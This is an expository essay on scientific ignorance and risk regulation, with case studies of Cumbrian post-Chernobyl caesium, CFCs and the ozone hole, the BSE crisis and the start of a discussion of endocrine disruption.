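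### Manufactured ignorance and unasked questions

Some ignorance persists because nobody funds the research that would reduce it. The sociologists David Hess and Scott Frickel use the term "undone science" for research that communities or campaigners want but institutions don't fund. The Great Transition Initiative's *Democratizing Science* gives the example of less common diseases, which attract little investment because treatments would not be profitable. There was undone science in Cumbria too. When farmers asked for pre-Chernobyl measurements of caesium on the hilltops, the ministry sent them a document with only later data, and then figures for the coast. Nisbet confirms that nobody had measured the uplands before the accident.

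One farmer told Wynne's team that the authorities deliberately avoided testing people's bodies for radiation, because high readings might one day be used against the authorities. The sociologist Linsey McGoey calls this sort of conduct strategic ignorance. Ribbonfarm's *Cooperative Ignorance* (2015) quotes her argument about a scandal at the French bank Société Générale, that senior staff benefited most from being able to insist that nobody could have detected it.

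The historian Robert Proctor popularised the word "agnotology" for the study of how ignorance comes about. Its standard example is the tobacco industry, which for decades paid for research and publicity that made the link between smoking and cancer look doubtful. An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in 1969.

People can also produce ignorance unintentionally by the way they frame a question. Kourany and Carrier (2020), in *Science and the Production of Ignorance*, group such cases under "passive construction" and include ignorance that comes from researchers' focus, framework or methods. The scientists who studied peat overlooked its chemistry because they were investigating erosion, not because they wanted to hide it.

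In hindsight, any unasked question can look like a cover-up. To show that ignorance was manufactured, a critic needs evidence that someone expected an unwelcome answer and acted to prevent or hide it. Internal documents provided that evidence against the tobacco companies. The Cumbrian interviews contain suspicion but no such documents, and the hilltop data may also be missing because the ministry thought of Sellafield's pollution as a coastal problem. Manufactured ignorance and unasked questions also need different remedies. Disclosure rules and lawsuits can expose manufactured doubt, but they do little when officials have nothing to disclose. In that case, someone who sees the problem differently, such as a hill farmer, has to be able to change the question officials ask.

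### Does this make facts relative?

Wynne holds that some risk assessments are truer than others, even if all of them depend on social assumptions. In *Strife of Brian*, an interview with Antonsen and Nilsen (2013), he dismisses as stupid the idea that "we can believe what we want to believe". His example is a factual correction he made with Bill Keepin, a former energy modeller, which he calls "straightforward science". In the 1980s they examined an influential study of the world's energy future by an international institute in Austria. The study had thousands of variables and, in Wynne's summary, called for a new nuclear power station every two days for fifty years, or about 9,000 in total. Keepin and Wynne found that the results followed so directly from the chosen inputs that a pocket calculator could reproduce them. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who had backed the study, had colleagues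 check their critique and found nothing wrong with it.

Some of Wynne's other statements are easier to criticise. He described the rival definitions at the Windscale inquiry as "equally legitimate", and in the Cumbrian paper he treats beliefs, including scientific ones, as products of the social networks people identify with. If beliefs were only that, nobody could say that the 1986 forecast was wrong. But his argument depends on the forecast being wrong, and it was wrong because caesium stays mobile in peat regardless of anyone's loyalties.

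A narrower claim avoids the difficulty. "Solvent K irritates the lungs of 1 worker in 1,000 if the fans run" is true or false for everybody. Owners and workers can accept this statement and still disagree about whether the fans will run and whether that is the figure they need. The narrower claim also doesn't imply that every opinion is equally well founded. The farmers were right about grazing because they had spent their lives managing it, but they had only a reasonable suspicion about the source of the caesium, and it took measurements to show how much of that suspicion was true.

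## Could the damage to the ozone layer have been foreseen?

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. A layer of it, mostly between 15 and 35 kilometres up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet sunlight that causes sunburn and skin cancer. Stirling treats the damage CFCs did to this layer as a product of ignorance, and the European Environment Agency calls it "a very strong candidate" for that label in the decades before 1974. Whether the label fits depends on the date and on whether the harm in question is the gradual thinning of ozone worldwide or the hole that opens over Antarctica every spring.

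### CFCs before 1974

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all of them poisonous, and leaks killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, looked for a safer coolant with two colleagues and chose dichlorodifluoromethane, now called CFC-12. To show the American Chemical Society in 1930 that the gas was neither flammable nor poisonous, Midgley inhaled a lungful and breathed it out over a candle. The candle went out and he was unharmed. Manufacturers later put CFCs into spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids.

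Anyone listing the possible harms of a coolant in 1930 would have included poisoning, fire, explosion and corrosion. CFCs posed little risk of any of these, and much less than the coolants they replaced, so the assessment was correct about the harms it covered.

Damage to ozone was not among the anticipated risks of CFCs, although scientists soon had several of the facts needed to foresee it. Physicists had known about the ozone layer since 1913. Sydney Chapman explained in 1930 how sunlight makes ozone, and in 1934 he speculated about clearing a hole in the layer so that astronomers could see ultraviolet starlight. Also in 1934, the chemists Ronald Norrish and G. H. J. Neville published laboratory work on how chlorine and light together decompose ozone. But nobody had a reason to connect any of this with refrigerators. No instrument could detect CFCs in ordinary air, and nobody knew that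 they would carry chlorine up to the ozone layer. This was societal ignorance, because better communication between offices would not have supplied the missing fact.

In the 1950s, the British scientist James Lovelock invented a detector that could find a few parts of a gas in a trillion parts of air. On a voyage from Britain to Antarctica in 1971 and 1972, he found CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, in every one of about 50 air samples. The amount in the atmosphere roughly matched the total that factories had ever made, so almost nothing was removing it.

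Lovelock, Maggs and Wade reported the results in *Nature* in January 1973 and wrote that the presence of these compounds "constitutes no conceivable hazard". They were interested in using the gas to trace the movement of air and water. Lovelock later said that the sentence should have read "no conceivable toxic hazard", which would have been true at those concentrations. The original wording still illustrates ignorance, because Lovelock had ruled out poisoning but had not thought of the threat to the ozone layer that two chemists described seventeen months later.

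### The hypothesis of 1974

By then scientists were already worried about ozone for other reasons. IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) describes warnings by the chemist Paul Crutzen and others in the early 1970s that nitrogen from human activities could destroy ozone. A chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* dates the first fears about supersonic aircraft such as Concorde to 1970 and 1971. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying exhaust from the planned Space Shuttle, worked out that chlorine would destroy ozone too. They knew of no large source of chlorine at that height.

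Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, at the University of California, Irvine, started from Lovelock's measurements and asked what eventually happens to a gas that nothing near the ground can destroy. Their answer appeared in *Nature* in June 1974:

1. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with the chemicals that clean the lower air, and the sunlight that reaches the lower air does not break them up. Molina and Rowland estimated that they last 40 to 150 years.
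2. Over those years the air carries them above most of the ozone, where they meet shorter ultraviolet wavelengths that the ozone had been blocking. This light splits off a chlorine atom: CF₂Cl₂ + light → CF₂Cl + Cl
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Adding steps 3 and 4 gives O₃ + O → 2O₂. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can repeat the cycle. It can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, so a trace of gas can do a lot of damage. Sometimes the chlorine forms one of two compounds that don't destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). At any moment, these two "reservoirs" hold most of the chlorine in the ozone layer.

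The possible harm had now been described in enough detail for others to know what to look for. Within about two years, scientists using balloons had found both CFCs and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. They still disagreed about how much ozone would be lost, so the problem was now one of strict uncertainty rather than ignorance. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences expected the world eventually to lose about 7 per cent of its ozone if emissions continued at a steady rate. Its later reports put the figure at about 16 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The estimates changed so much because laboratories kept revising the speeds of dozens of reactions.

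*The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) recounts that in 1975 the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, an effect nobody had identified before. Within about a year, CFCs had become both a disputed hazard to ozone and an unexpected one to the climate.

The subtitle of that article exaggerates in calling the world's response to Molina and Rowland "immediate", as do the European Environment Agency's editors in complaining of "regulatory neglect" until there was firm evidence of actual effects. The Leicester chronology shows that the United States banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in 1978 and that the European Community adopted a voluntary agreement to limit production in 1979, years before anyone had shown that ozone was disappearing. Twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer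 in March 1985, but it did not oblige them to cut anything, and binding international limits came only in 1987.

The delay was harmful because more than half of all the CFCs ever produced were made after the warning. Production had been growing by roughly 10 per cent a year, so by 1974 all past output equalled only about ten years of production at that year's level. Production then stayed near that level for another fifteen years. Mégie (2006) argues that earlier precautionary measures would have prevented the problem, or eased it sooner, at a fairly modest extra cost.

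### The hole over Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay, at 76 degrees south, since the 1950s. Its instrument, a Dobson spectrophotometer, compares the strength of two ultraviolet wavelengths in sunlight, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. The bigger the difference, the more ozone is overhead. The amount is given in Dobson units, and 100 units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure, according to NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere.

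Until the early 1970s, ozone over Halley Bay averaged around 300 Dobson units in October, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone three millimetres thick at ground-level pressure. By October 1984 this spring average had fallen by a third, to around 200, while late summer levels had changed much less. Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin checked the result with a replacement instrument and with readings from a station farther north, and published it in *Nature* in May 1985. Scientists now count any area below 220 units as part of the hole, according to *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (Kovac, 2026).

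Only a year earlier the Academy had cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent. That was a global average for the distant future, so the two figures do not strictly contradict each other. But the models had predicted that most of the loss would occur at a height of about 40 kilometres, over many decades, whereas the Antarctic loss was happening below 25 kilometres, within a few weeks each spring.

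The 1974 reactions could not explain the Antarctic ozone loss. Step 4 needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower polar stratosphere when the sun is near the horizon. Most of the chlorine there should also have been bound in reservoir compounds. Farman's team suspected chlorine but got the chemistry wrong. Other scientists proposed that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, or that the solar cycle was producing extra nitrogen oxides.

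In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that clouds were releasing the chlorine. The process has four stages:

1. In winter a ring of wind, the polar vortex, isolates the air over Antarctica. Below about −78 °C, nitric acid and water form thin clouds in the stratosphere.
2. On the surface of the cloud particles the two reservoirs react with each other: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃. This hardly happens in the open air. The nitric acid stays in the particles, which removes the nitrogen that would otherwise lock the chlorine up again.
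3. When the sun returns, it splits each Cl₂ into two chlorine atoms, and they attack ozone as in 1974.
4. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with itself to form Cl₂O₂. Sunlight breaks this up and frees both chlorine atoms, so the cycle no longer needs free oxygen. Luisa and Mario Molina worked out this stage in 1987.

The overall reaction is 2O₃ → 3O₂. Here, too, some of the relevant knowledge was already available. Satellites had photographed the clouds, and chemists knew that chlorine nitrate reacts on the walls of glass vessels, which they considered a laboratory nuisance. Modellers left out reactions on surfaces because the stratosphere contains so few particles.

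In September 1987, measurements from a NASA aircraft inside the ozone hole showed that chlorine monoxide rose steeply where ozone fell, which settled the argument about the cause. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before the scientists had released these results. The protocol originally required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century.

Scientists did not expect the ozone hole to form where it did, in that season or so quickly. The 1974 warning gave them a reason to monitor ozone, but not to focus on Antarctica in October. Yet by the time the hole was reported in 1985, people had known for eleven years that CFCs could destroy ozone, and governments could have restricted CFCs on that knowledge alone. The hole is therefore good evidence that a correct warning can miss the worst part of the harm, but it does little to show that ignorance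 was why regulators did nothing in the early 1980s.

### Did NASA throw the data away?

The European Environment Agency's editors write that a satellite programme had earlier detected major ozone depletion, but that the results were "considered suspect and set aside". This is milder than a popular version of the story, in which NASA's computers had detected the hole for years and deleted the readings as errors. The editors also describe the discovery on the ground as essentially an accident, the by-product of an experiment with another purpose.

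The satellite, Nimbus 7, had been measuring ozone since late 1978. Richard McPeters, one of the NASA scientists responsible for the data, has explained that the software flagged any value below 180 Dobson units, because nobody had ever reliably recorded one so low, but kept the flagged values. In 1984 the team noticed a sudden increase in flags for October 1983 and compared the flagged values with data from the ground station at the South Pole. That station had reported about 300 units, which later proved wrong. The team nevertheless decided that the low values were real, and had submitted a paper to a conference for the summer of 1985 when Farman's article came out. In 1986 NASA published satellite maps showing that the loss covered the whole of Antarctica.

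The agency's editors are right that the satellite recorded the loss before anyone published it, and that its values looked suspect at first. Saying the values were "set aside" is misleading if it suggests that NASA discarded them or stopped looking. The flag also explains less than the story implies, because in the first few Antarctic springs almost all the readings stayed above 180 Dobson units and the software passed them as normal. Those readings were already low, but nobody was comparing them with a record like Halley Bay's, which went back to the 1950s. The satellite's own record did not go back that far.

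Calling the discovery an "accident" is also only partly right. The British programme was not looking for damage from CFCs, and Shanklin has said that he first plotted the figures for an open day, expecting to reassure visitors that ozone had not changed. But the instrument at Halley Bay was there to measure ozone, and only the result was unexpected. The chapter on CFCs in the 2001 volume is a participant's account, since Farman wrote it, as the agency acknowledges.

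### Was persistence warning enough?

By 1973, readers of Lovelock's paper could tell that CFC-11 had the properties that the European Environment Agency's editors count as warnings in themselves. The editors are right that these properties showed how long any problem would last. Countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. Yet the amount left in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by only about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

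The novelty, persistence and spread of CFCs would have been a weak reason to reject them in 1930. The gases persisted because they were inert, which also made them safe in a kitchen. The alternative was to keep using coolants that were already killing people. Persistence and spread also do not show how bad the harm will be. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Crutzen concluded that if industry had chosen compounds of bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does, the world would have had a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, during the 1970s. A regulator who looked only at novelty, persistence and spread could not have distinguished those compounds from CFCs. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, attributed the eventual escape to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

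The persistence of CFCs was a good reason to ask where they ended up. Rowland and Molina asked this and found the answer in about three months, using published data and no new equipment. Manufacturers had already thought of the question. In 1972 DuPont, the largest of them, invited the others to a meeting to discuss paying for research on what happened to CFCs in the environment. Somebody could probably have worked out the mechanism a few years earlier, once scientists understood in the early 1970s how traces of other gases destroy ozone. It is much less likely that anyone could have done so in the 1930s or 1940s. A modest response, such as measuring the gas and tracing its fate before production grew, would have cost little and would not have required anyone to guess the harm.

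### The ozone layer in 2026

The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in a single year reflects the weather more than the effect of the treaty. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, which made more of the cold air in which the clouds form. The hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

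WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish a full assessment of ozone depletion every four years. In the 2022 assessment, they projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries keep to their policies. They have issued the executive summary of the next one, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report is due at the end of the year. The 2026 assessment also covers proposals to cool the climate by spraying particles into the stratosphere, which would add surfaces for the reactions that Solomon identified.

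Recovery may take longer than the 2022 dates suggest. The Montreal Protocol allows factories to use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock (raw materials for making other chemicals) because little was expected to escape. Forecasters assumed that 0.5 per cent would leak. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (2026) estimates 3.6 per cent, enough to delay recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years (range 6 to 11). Feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, partly to make the gases that replaced CFCs, according to Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*. Like the unexplained CFC-11 emissions of the 2010s, the leaks reflect a failure to check a known source rather than a new kind of harm.

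Spacecraft are a more recent concern, although Stolarski and Cicerone were studying rocket exhaust before anyone had linked CFCs to ozone loss. *The Atmospheric Impacts of Re-entry and Launch* (2026), by the AIRL Working Group, reports that satellites are being launched at ten times the rate of a decade ago. To protect people on the ground, the industry designs them to burn up completely when they fall. The burning metal leaves particles of aluminium oxide, which could help to turn chlorine into forms that attack ozone. Brown (2026), in *The world banned CFCs and put the ozone layer on a path to recovery*, calls this threat credible but notes that model estimates of its scale differ widely. Launches also damage the ozone layer, and solid fuels appear to be the worst, according to Stanley (2026), in *Rocket Launches and Reentries Harm Earth's Ozone Layer*.

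Gunn (2026), in *We fixed the ozone crisis once*, cites projections that launches in 2030 would reduce ozone by 0.17 per cent under modest growth and 0.29 per cent under very rapid growth, and describes these figures as yearly rates of loss. In the underlying study, by Laura Revell and colleagues, they are the amounts by which average ozone for the year would be lower. The difference is large, because a loss of 0.29 per cent every year would add up to nearly 3 per cent in a decade. Knowledge of the threat from spacecraft is now at the stage that knowledge of the threat from CFCs had reached in 1974. Scientists have described the harm and know what to measure, but cannot yet say how large it will be.

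## Was the spread of BSE to people a surprise or a dismissed possibility?

British vets first identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in November 1986. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. Stirling groups BSE with ozone depletion as a problem whose mechanisms and outcomes were unexpected. But three things went wrong: a new disease arose in cattle, it spread to people, and infected tissue kept entering the food supply after the government had introduced controls. Officials knew far more about the second and third dangers than about the first.

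Many of the officials' internal papers are public because of an inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips, which took evidence from more than 600 witnesses. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) is fairly lenient towards the officials. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone, in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, a chapter of the first *Late lessons* volume, draw on much of the same evidence but judge them considerably more harshly.

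### Prions and cattle feed

BSE belongs to a family of diseases that leave the brain full of tiny holes, like a sponge. Sheep in Britain have had one of them, scrapie, for more than 200 years. The best-known human form is Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD). The cause is a prion, a misfolded version of a protein that healthy brain cells make. Prions make normal copies of the protein misfold too, and over several years the damage spreads through the brain. Prions contain no genes, and they often survive heat and disinfectants that kill bacteria and viruses. The biochemist Stanley Prusiner proposed in 1982 that prions cause these diseases, and many scientists still doubted it when BSE appeared.

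Cattle caught BSE from their feed. Since at least the early twentieth century, renderers had cooked slaughterhouse waste to separate the fat from a protein-rich powder called meat and bone meal, which farmers fed to livestock. So the remains of infected cattle went into feed for other cattle. If, for example, each infected carcass infected ten more animals and the disease took five years to show, one case would become 1,000 in fifteen years, and vets would have seen almost no sick cattle for most of that time.

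### Could anyone have expected a new cattle disease?

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone list the warnings that came before 1986, and none describes a brain disease in cattle. In 1979 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which advised the British government, recommended minimum standards for rendering because the process could spread and multiply pathogens. The Labour government lost an election before it could act, and the Conservatives dropped the proposal as unnecessary and too restrictive. It is unclear whether the standards would have helped, because a treatment that kills ordinary bacteria in feed can leave prions intact.

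In the mid-1970s, the US Department of Agriculture decided to keep sheep and goats that had scrapie, or had been exposed to it, out of food for both people and animals. It wanted to protect other flocks and was also worried about a possible link between scrapie and CJD. Britain did nothing similar. There was also a precedent in the outbreaks of a similar brain disease on American mink farms since 1947, which researchers suspected came from the feed.

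A well-read vet in 1980 could have known that diseases of this kind might spread through feed, but would have had no particular reason to examine cows' brains. BSE in cattle was therefore a case of ignorance, though a less complete one than the threat to ozone in 1930, when nobody knew that CFCs would reach the ozone layer. The American rule about sheep might even have prevented BSE by accident, but only if BSE came from scrapie, which Van Zwanenberg and Millstone regard as unsettled. If the disease began spontaneously in a cow, the rule would not have stopped it.

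### What officials knew about the danger to people

The Ministry of Agriculture considered the danger to people from the start. The papers show a growing difference between what officials and advisers wrote privately and what ministers did or said:

| Date | Inside government | Action or public statement |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1986 | Ministry vets recognise that BSE might infect people, but think it unlikely | The ministry forbids its laboratory staff to discuss the disease with outsiders |
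| Early 1988 | A senior official writes that "we cannot say there is no risk" | The agriculture minister refuses to pay for the destruction of sick cattle, and people go on eating them |
| February 1989 | An expert committee calls the risk remote but warns that a mistake would be serious | The government repeats both points in Parliament and describes its further measures as "extreme prudence" |
| May–June 1990 | Advisers warn against stating categorically that there is no risk | The minister tells Parliament of "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe" |

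The minister in 1990 was John Gummer, who three weeks earlier had offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras.

Human infection with BSE was a recognised possibility, but nobody had a sound basis for giving it a probability. Nobody knew which parts of a cow carried the disease, how much infected tissue a person could safely eat, or how long the disease would take to appear. No test could detect it in a live animal that still looked healthy. Officials reasoned by analogy that because people had eaten sheep with scrapie for two centuries without any sign of harm, they could probably eat cattle with BSE safely. But the analogy was weak even then. Experiments published in 1987 had shown that once scrapie jumps to a new species, nobody can predict which species it will infect next. From 1990, vets found that domestic cats were catching BSE from food, although cats do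 not catch scrapie.

The government set up the expert committee that reported in 1989, chaired by the zoologist Richard Southwood, only because its chief medical officer insisted. The ministry had waited about 17 months before telling him that the disease existed. At its first meeting, on 20 June 1988, the committee demanded that sick cattle be kept out of food. Its report, as summarised in Hansard, concluded that cattle would probably prove a "dead-end host", meaning that the disease would go no further. The report advised makers of baby food to avoid cattle brains and certain other organs, but saw no need to label products containing brains for older children and adults. It is hard to see why they should have eaten these organs unknowingly if the organs were dangerous enough to keep from babies.

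Southwood said in 1996 that his committee had thought about banning all cattle brains from food but "felt it was a no-goer", because the ministry already considered the committee's proposals revolutionary. Although this judgement was political, ministers could present the committee's advice as purely scientific. The public had no way of knowing that the scientists had left out a measure because they expected officials to reject it.

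### Absence of evidence

Ministers often pointed out that there was no evidence of harm to people. An absence of cases is informative only if cases would probably have appeared by then. Suppose an official in 1988 put the chance that BSE could infect people at 10 per cent. The official also expected such a slow disease that, even if BSE was infectious, there was a 95 per cent chance of seeing no human cases by 1990. Two years without a case should then change the estimate to:

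(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.095

The chance falls from 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent, so two quiet years should have reassured the official hardly at all.

Research could have provided better evidence, but much of it started late. The ministry did not fund work until 1989 on whether cows pass BSE to their calves. According to the European Environment Agency, that research eventually showed that they do, although this route cannot have been common, since the epidemic shrank as contaminated feed disappeared. It was 1996 before scientists began feeding scrapie to cattle to test the favoured theory of where BSE came from. A random survey of cattle brains in slaughterhouses would have shown, at fairly low cost, how many infected but healthy-looking animals people were eating. The only such survey by 2001 took place in 1999 and covered cattle already barred from food. The agency's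 editors call this a classic case of mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm".

Some of this ignorance was deliberate. Documents show this for BSE, whereas the Cumbrian sheep farmers who suspected the authorities of avoiding unwelcome answers had none to prove it. One official opposed making BSE notifiable, which would have required farmers to report cases, because it "might imply to the general public we know something they don't". Officials also kept the Public Health Laboratory Service, the national body for tracking new diseases, out of BSE policy because involving it would have looked like admitting a risk to people. Most medical researchers and other departments heard of BSE only in early 1988, so the ministry's secrecy caused institutional ignorance in the rest of the government for more than a year.

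Surveillance of human disease worked better. Somebody had already described the possible harm, so doctors could look for it. The Southwood report led the government to arrange for doctors to watch for changes in the pattern of CJD, and in 1995 they began to find an unusual form, now called variant CJD, in very young people. According to *Overview and evaluation of 15 years of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease surveillance in Belgium*, the median age at death is 28 for variant CJD and 62 to 68 for the ordinary form, and the median illness lasts 14 months instead of four to six.

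### Controls on feed and in slaughterhouses

In July 1988 the government banned the feeding of cattle and sheep remains to cattle and sheep. It still allowed farmers to feed the remains to pigs and poultry, which ate most of the meal made from them, because renderers would have lost their main market under a wider ban. Traces of pig and poultry feed got into cattle feed for about six more years and greatly prolonged the epidemic. Later experiments showed that a cow can catch BSE from a milligram of infected brain.

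Britain also kept selling the meal abroad. Exports to the rest of the European Community doubled from 12,553 tonnes in 1988 to 25,005 tonnes in 1989. The European Commission asked Britain to stop that summer, and Britain refused.

The main protection for people came in November 1989, when the ministry banned brains, spinal cords and certain other organs of cattle from human food. It acted after learning that pet food makers were about to remove the same organs from their products. The ministry chose organs that were easy to remove and worth little. It left out lymph nodes and nerves, which were almost certainly infectious but impractical to remove. It also exempted calves under six months, because removing their spinal cords would have raised costs.

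Some gaps would have been cheap to close. Machines that strip the last scraps of meat from bones also pick up nervous tissue, and the scraps went into processed food. Officials discussed this in September 1989, saw that banning the scraps would be hard without admitting other dangers, and "agreed not to raise it". In February 1990 environmental health officers warned that slaughterhouse workers were contaminating head meat by splitting skulls to remove the brain before cutting off the meat. They recommended cutting off the meat first. Ministers were inclined to agree, but civil servants persuaded them that a new rule would lead to demands for more.

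Millstone and Van Zwanenberg (2007), in *Mad Cow Disease*, argue that poor early decisions left the government with fewer options later. Once ministers had called beef perfectly safe, any further control implied that it hadn't been. The reassurance also weakened the controls already in force. Inspectors who made surprise visits in 1995 found that 48 per cent of slaughterhouses were breaking the rules on banned organs. A representative of the people who enforced those rules said official statements had made the rules look like "a bit of window dressing". How much infected tissue people ate depended partly on whether slaughterhouse workers believed the rules mattered, which is an example of what Wynne calls indeterminacy.

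### The toll and the forecasts

By October 2000 more than 170,000 British cattle had died of BSE or been destroyed because of it. Britain also slaughtered millions of healthy cattle, because from 1996 it barred most animals over thirty months old from human food. The European Union banned British beef exports in March 1996, ending a trade worth £700 million a year. The European Court later upheld the ban. In 1998 the government expected its agriculture departments to spend £4.2 billion on the crisis between 1996 and 2001.

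The cost of acting earlier would have depended on how much the government tried to do. Eliminating BSE would have meant slaughtering almost the whole national herd, at an estimated cost of £12 billion to £15 billion. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that buying and destroying the cattle that fell visibly ill in 1987 and early 1988 would have cost about £1.5 million. Comparing that with the £4.2 billion makes the measure look better than it was, because it would have left infected cattle that looked healthy in the food supply. According to one estimate they cite, between mid-1988 and the end of 1989 alone, people ate 30,000 cattle that were at least halfway through the incubation period.

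Variant CJD had killed 233 people in 12 countries by July 2024, according to *Variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease surveillance in Spain, 1993–2021* (De Pedro-Cuesta, García López and colleagues, 2026). Most of them were in Britain. *Variant CJD* (Ritchie, Peden and Barria, 2021) reports 178 cases there, not including infections from blood transfusions.

Early forecasts of human cases varied enormously. In 1997 the epidemiologist Simon Cousens and colleagues projected between 75 and 80,000 cases in Britain. In 1999 the neurologist John Collinge thought there might be no more than another 100, or as many as a million. The actual total is close to the bottom of both ranges.

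The forecasters' main difficulty was that they didn't know the incubation period. If people usually fell ill about ten years after infection, the cases of the late 1990s were a large part of the epidemic, but if it usually took thirty years or more, those cases were only the beginning. Kuru, a related disease that spread in Papua New Guinea when people ate their dead relatives at funerals, had sometimes taken more than forty years to appear. This was an unusually clear case of strict uncertainty, because everyone agreed on the outcome to count and honest estimates still differed by a factor of thousands.

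Some of that uncertainty remains. Almost all the victims so far have had the same version of the prion protein gene, which about 40 per cent of British people share, and Ritchie and colleagues say cases could appear later in people with other versions. *Cultural factors that affected the spatial and temporal epidemiology of kuru* mentions studies suggesting that many more people in Britain may be silently infected. The largest such survey, from 2013, found abnormal prion protein in 16 of 32,441 appendices. But a later survey also found it in a few appendices from people who had probably never eaten infected beef, so it may not always be a sign of BSE.

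The low death toll does not justify the reassurances of 1990, because no minister could have known then whether the eventual number would be closer to 200 or 80,000.

### Ignorance, strict uncertainty and neglect

Stirling's label of ignorance fits the new cattle disease until the first diagnoses in 1986, and the European Environment Agency also names BSE as an example of societal ignorance. The danger to people became a matter of strict uncertainty almost as soon as vets identified the disease, because they had named the outcome and lacked only its probability. The ministry's papers show that officials identified this danger but gave it too little weight, although the economists Aldy and Viscusi (2013) write in *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows* that officials "failed to identify the risk to humans". The slaughterhouse failures were neglect, because officials knew which organs to remove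 and an inspector could see whether a carcass still contained its spinal cord.

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone blame this neglect on the ministry's conflicting duties to promote the food industry and to protect the public from it. The BSE Inquiry denied that the ministry's policy favoured farmers over consumers. It concluded that officials sincerely thought the risk was remote, and that this belief made them less rigorous. In a passage quoted by The Independent, it wrote of the officials that "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen".

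Sincere disbelief explains the poor enforcement fairly well, but not the minister's decision in February 1988 to leave sick cattle in the food supply against the advice of senior officials. The minister's private secretary recorded the reasons: nobody had found savings to pay for the compensation, sugar beet growers had been asking for similar help, and exports would suffer. Southwood, in *'Too secret...too late'*, also judged the ministry too inclined to take a "soft" line with industry. Both explanations can be true, since people find it easier to believe that a danger is remote when acting on it would be expensive.

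Nobody can establish how many deaths each failure caused, because nobody knows which meals infected the victims. People had eaten many infected cattle before the first diagnosis, and no official could have prevented that by reading the evidence more carefully. The epidemiologist Roy Anderson and colleagues estimated in 1996 that about 450,000 infected cattle had entered the food supply before the ban on brains and other organs, and another 280,000 between the ban and the end of 1995. Most were in the early stages of the disease and probably carried little infection. Southwood doubted that anyone could ever be certain that lax enforcement after 1989 had caused even one death.

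## Why did safety testing miss endocrine disruption?

Toxicologists had been testing chemicals on animals for decades before they recognised endocrine disruption, whereas vets had no test for BSE in a cow that still looked healthy. Stirling attributes both failures to ignorance. An endocrine disruptor alters the hormone system and so harms an animal or its offspring. The usual tests looked for poisoning in animals given large doses, often as adults, so they could miss damage that began before birth or at very low concentrations.

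### Hormones and dose

Glands release hormones into the blood in tiny amounts to control other organs. Oestrogen enters a cell and binds to a receptor, a protein it fits, and together they turn certain genes up or down. Some industrial chemicals fit the same receptor and have the same effect. Others block the receptor or change how much hormone the body makes.

A simple formula gives the share of receptors that a substance occupies at concentration C, where K is the concentration that fills half of them:

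share occupied = C ÷ (C + K)

At a concentration of 10K, the substance fills 91 per cent of the receptors, and at a hundredth of that concentration it still fills 9 per cent. Someone who measured only the high concentration and scaled the result down in proportion would expect 0.9 per cent, a tenth of the true figure.

Toxicologists usually set a safe limit by giving groups of rats different doses and finding the highest one that does no visible harm. They divide that dose by 100 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and some people are more sensitive than others. A harmless dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight gives a limit of 0.5. This method assumes that harm rises with dose, so any dose below the limit is even safer. It also assumes that the toxicologists examined the right organ in animals of the right age.

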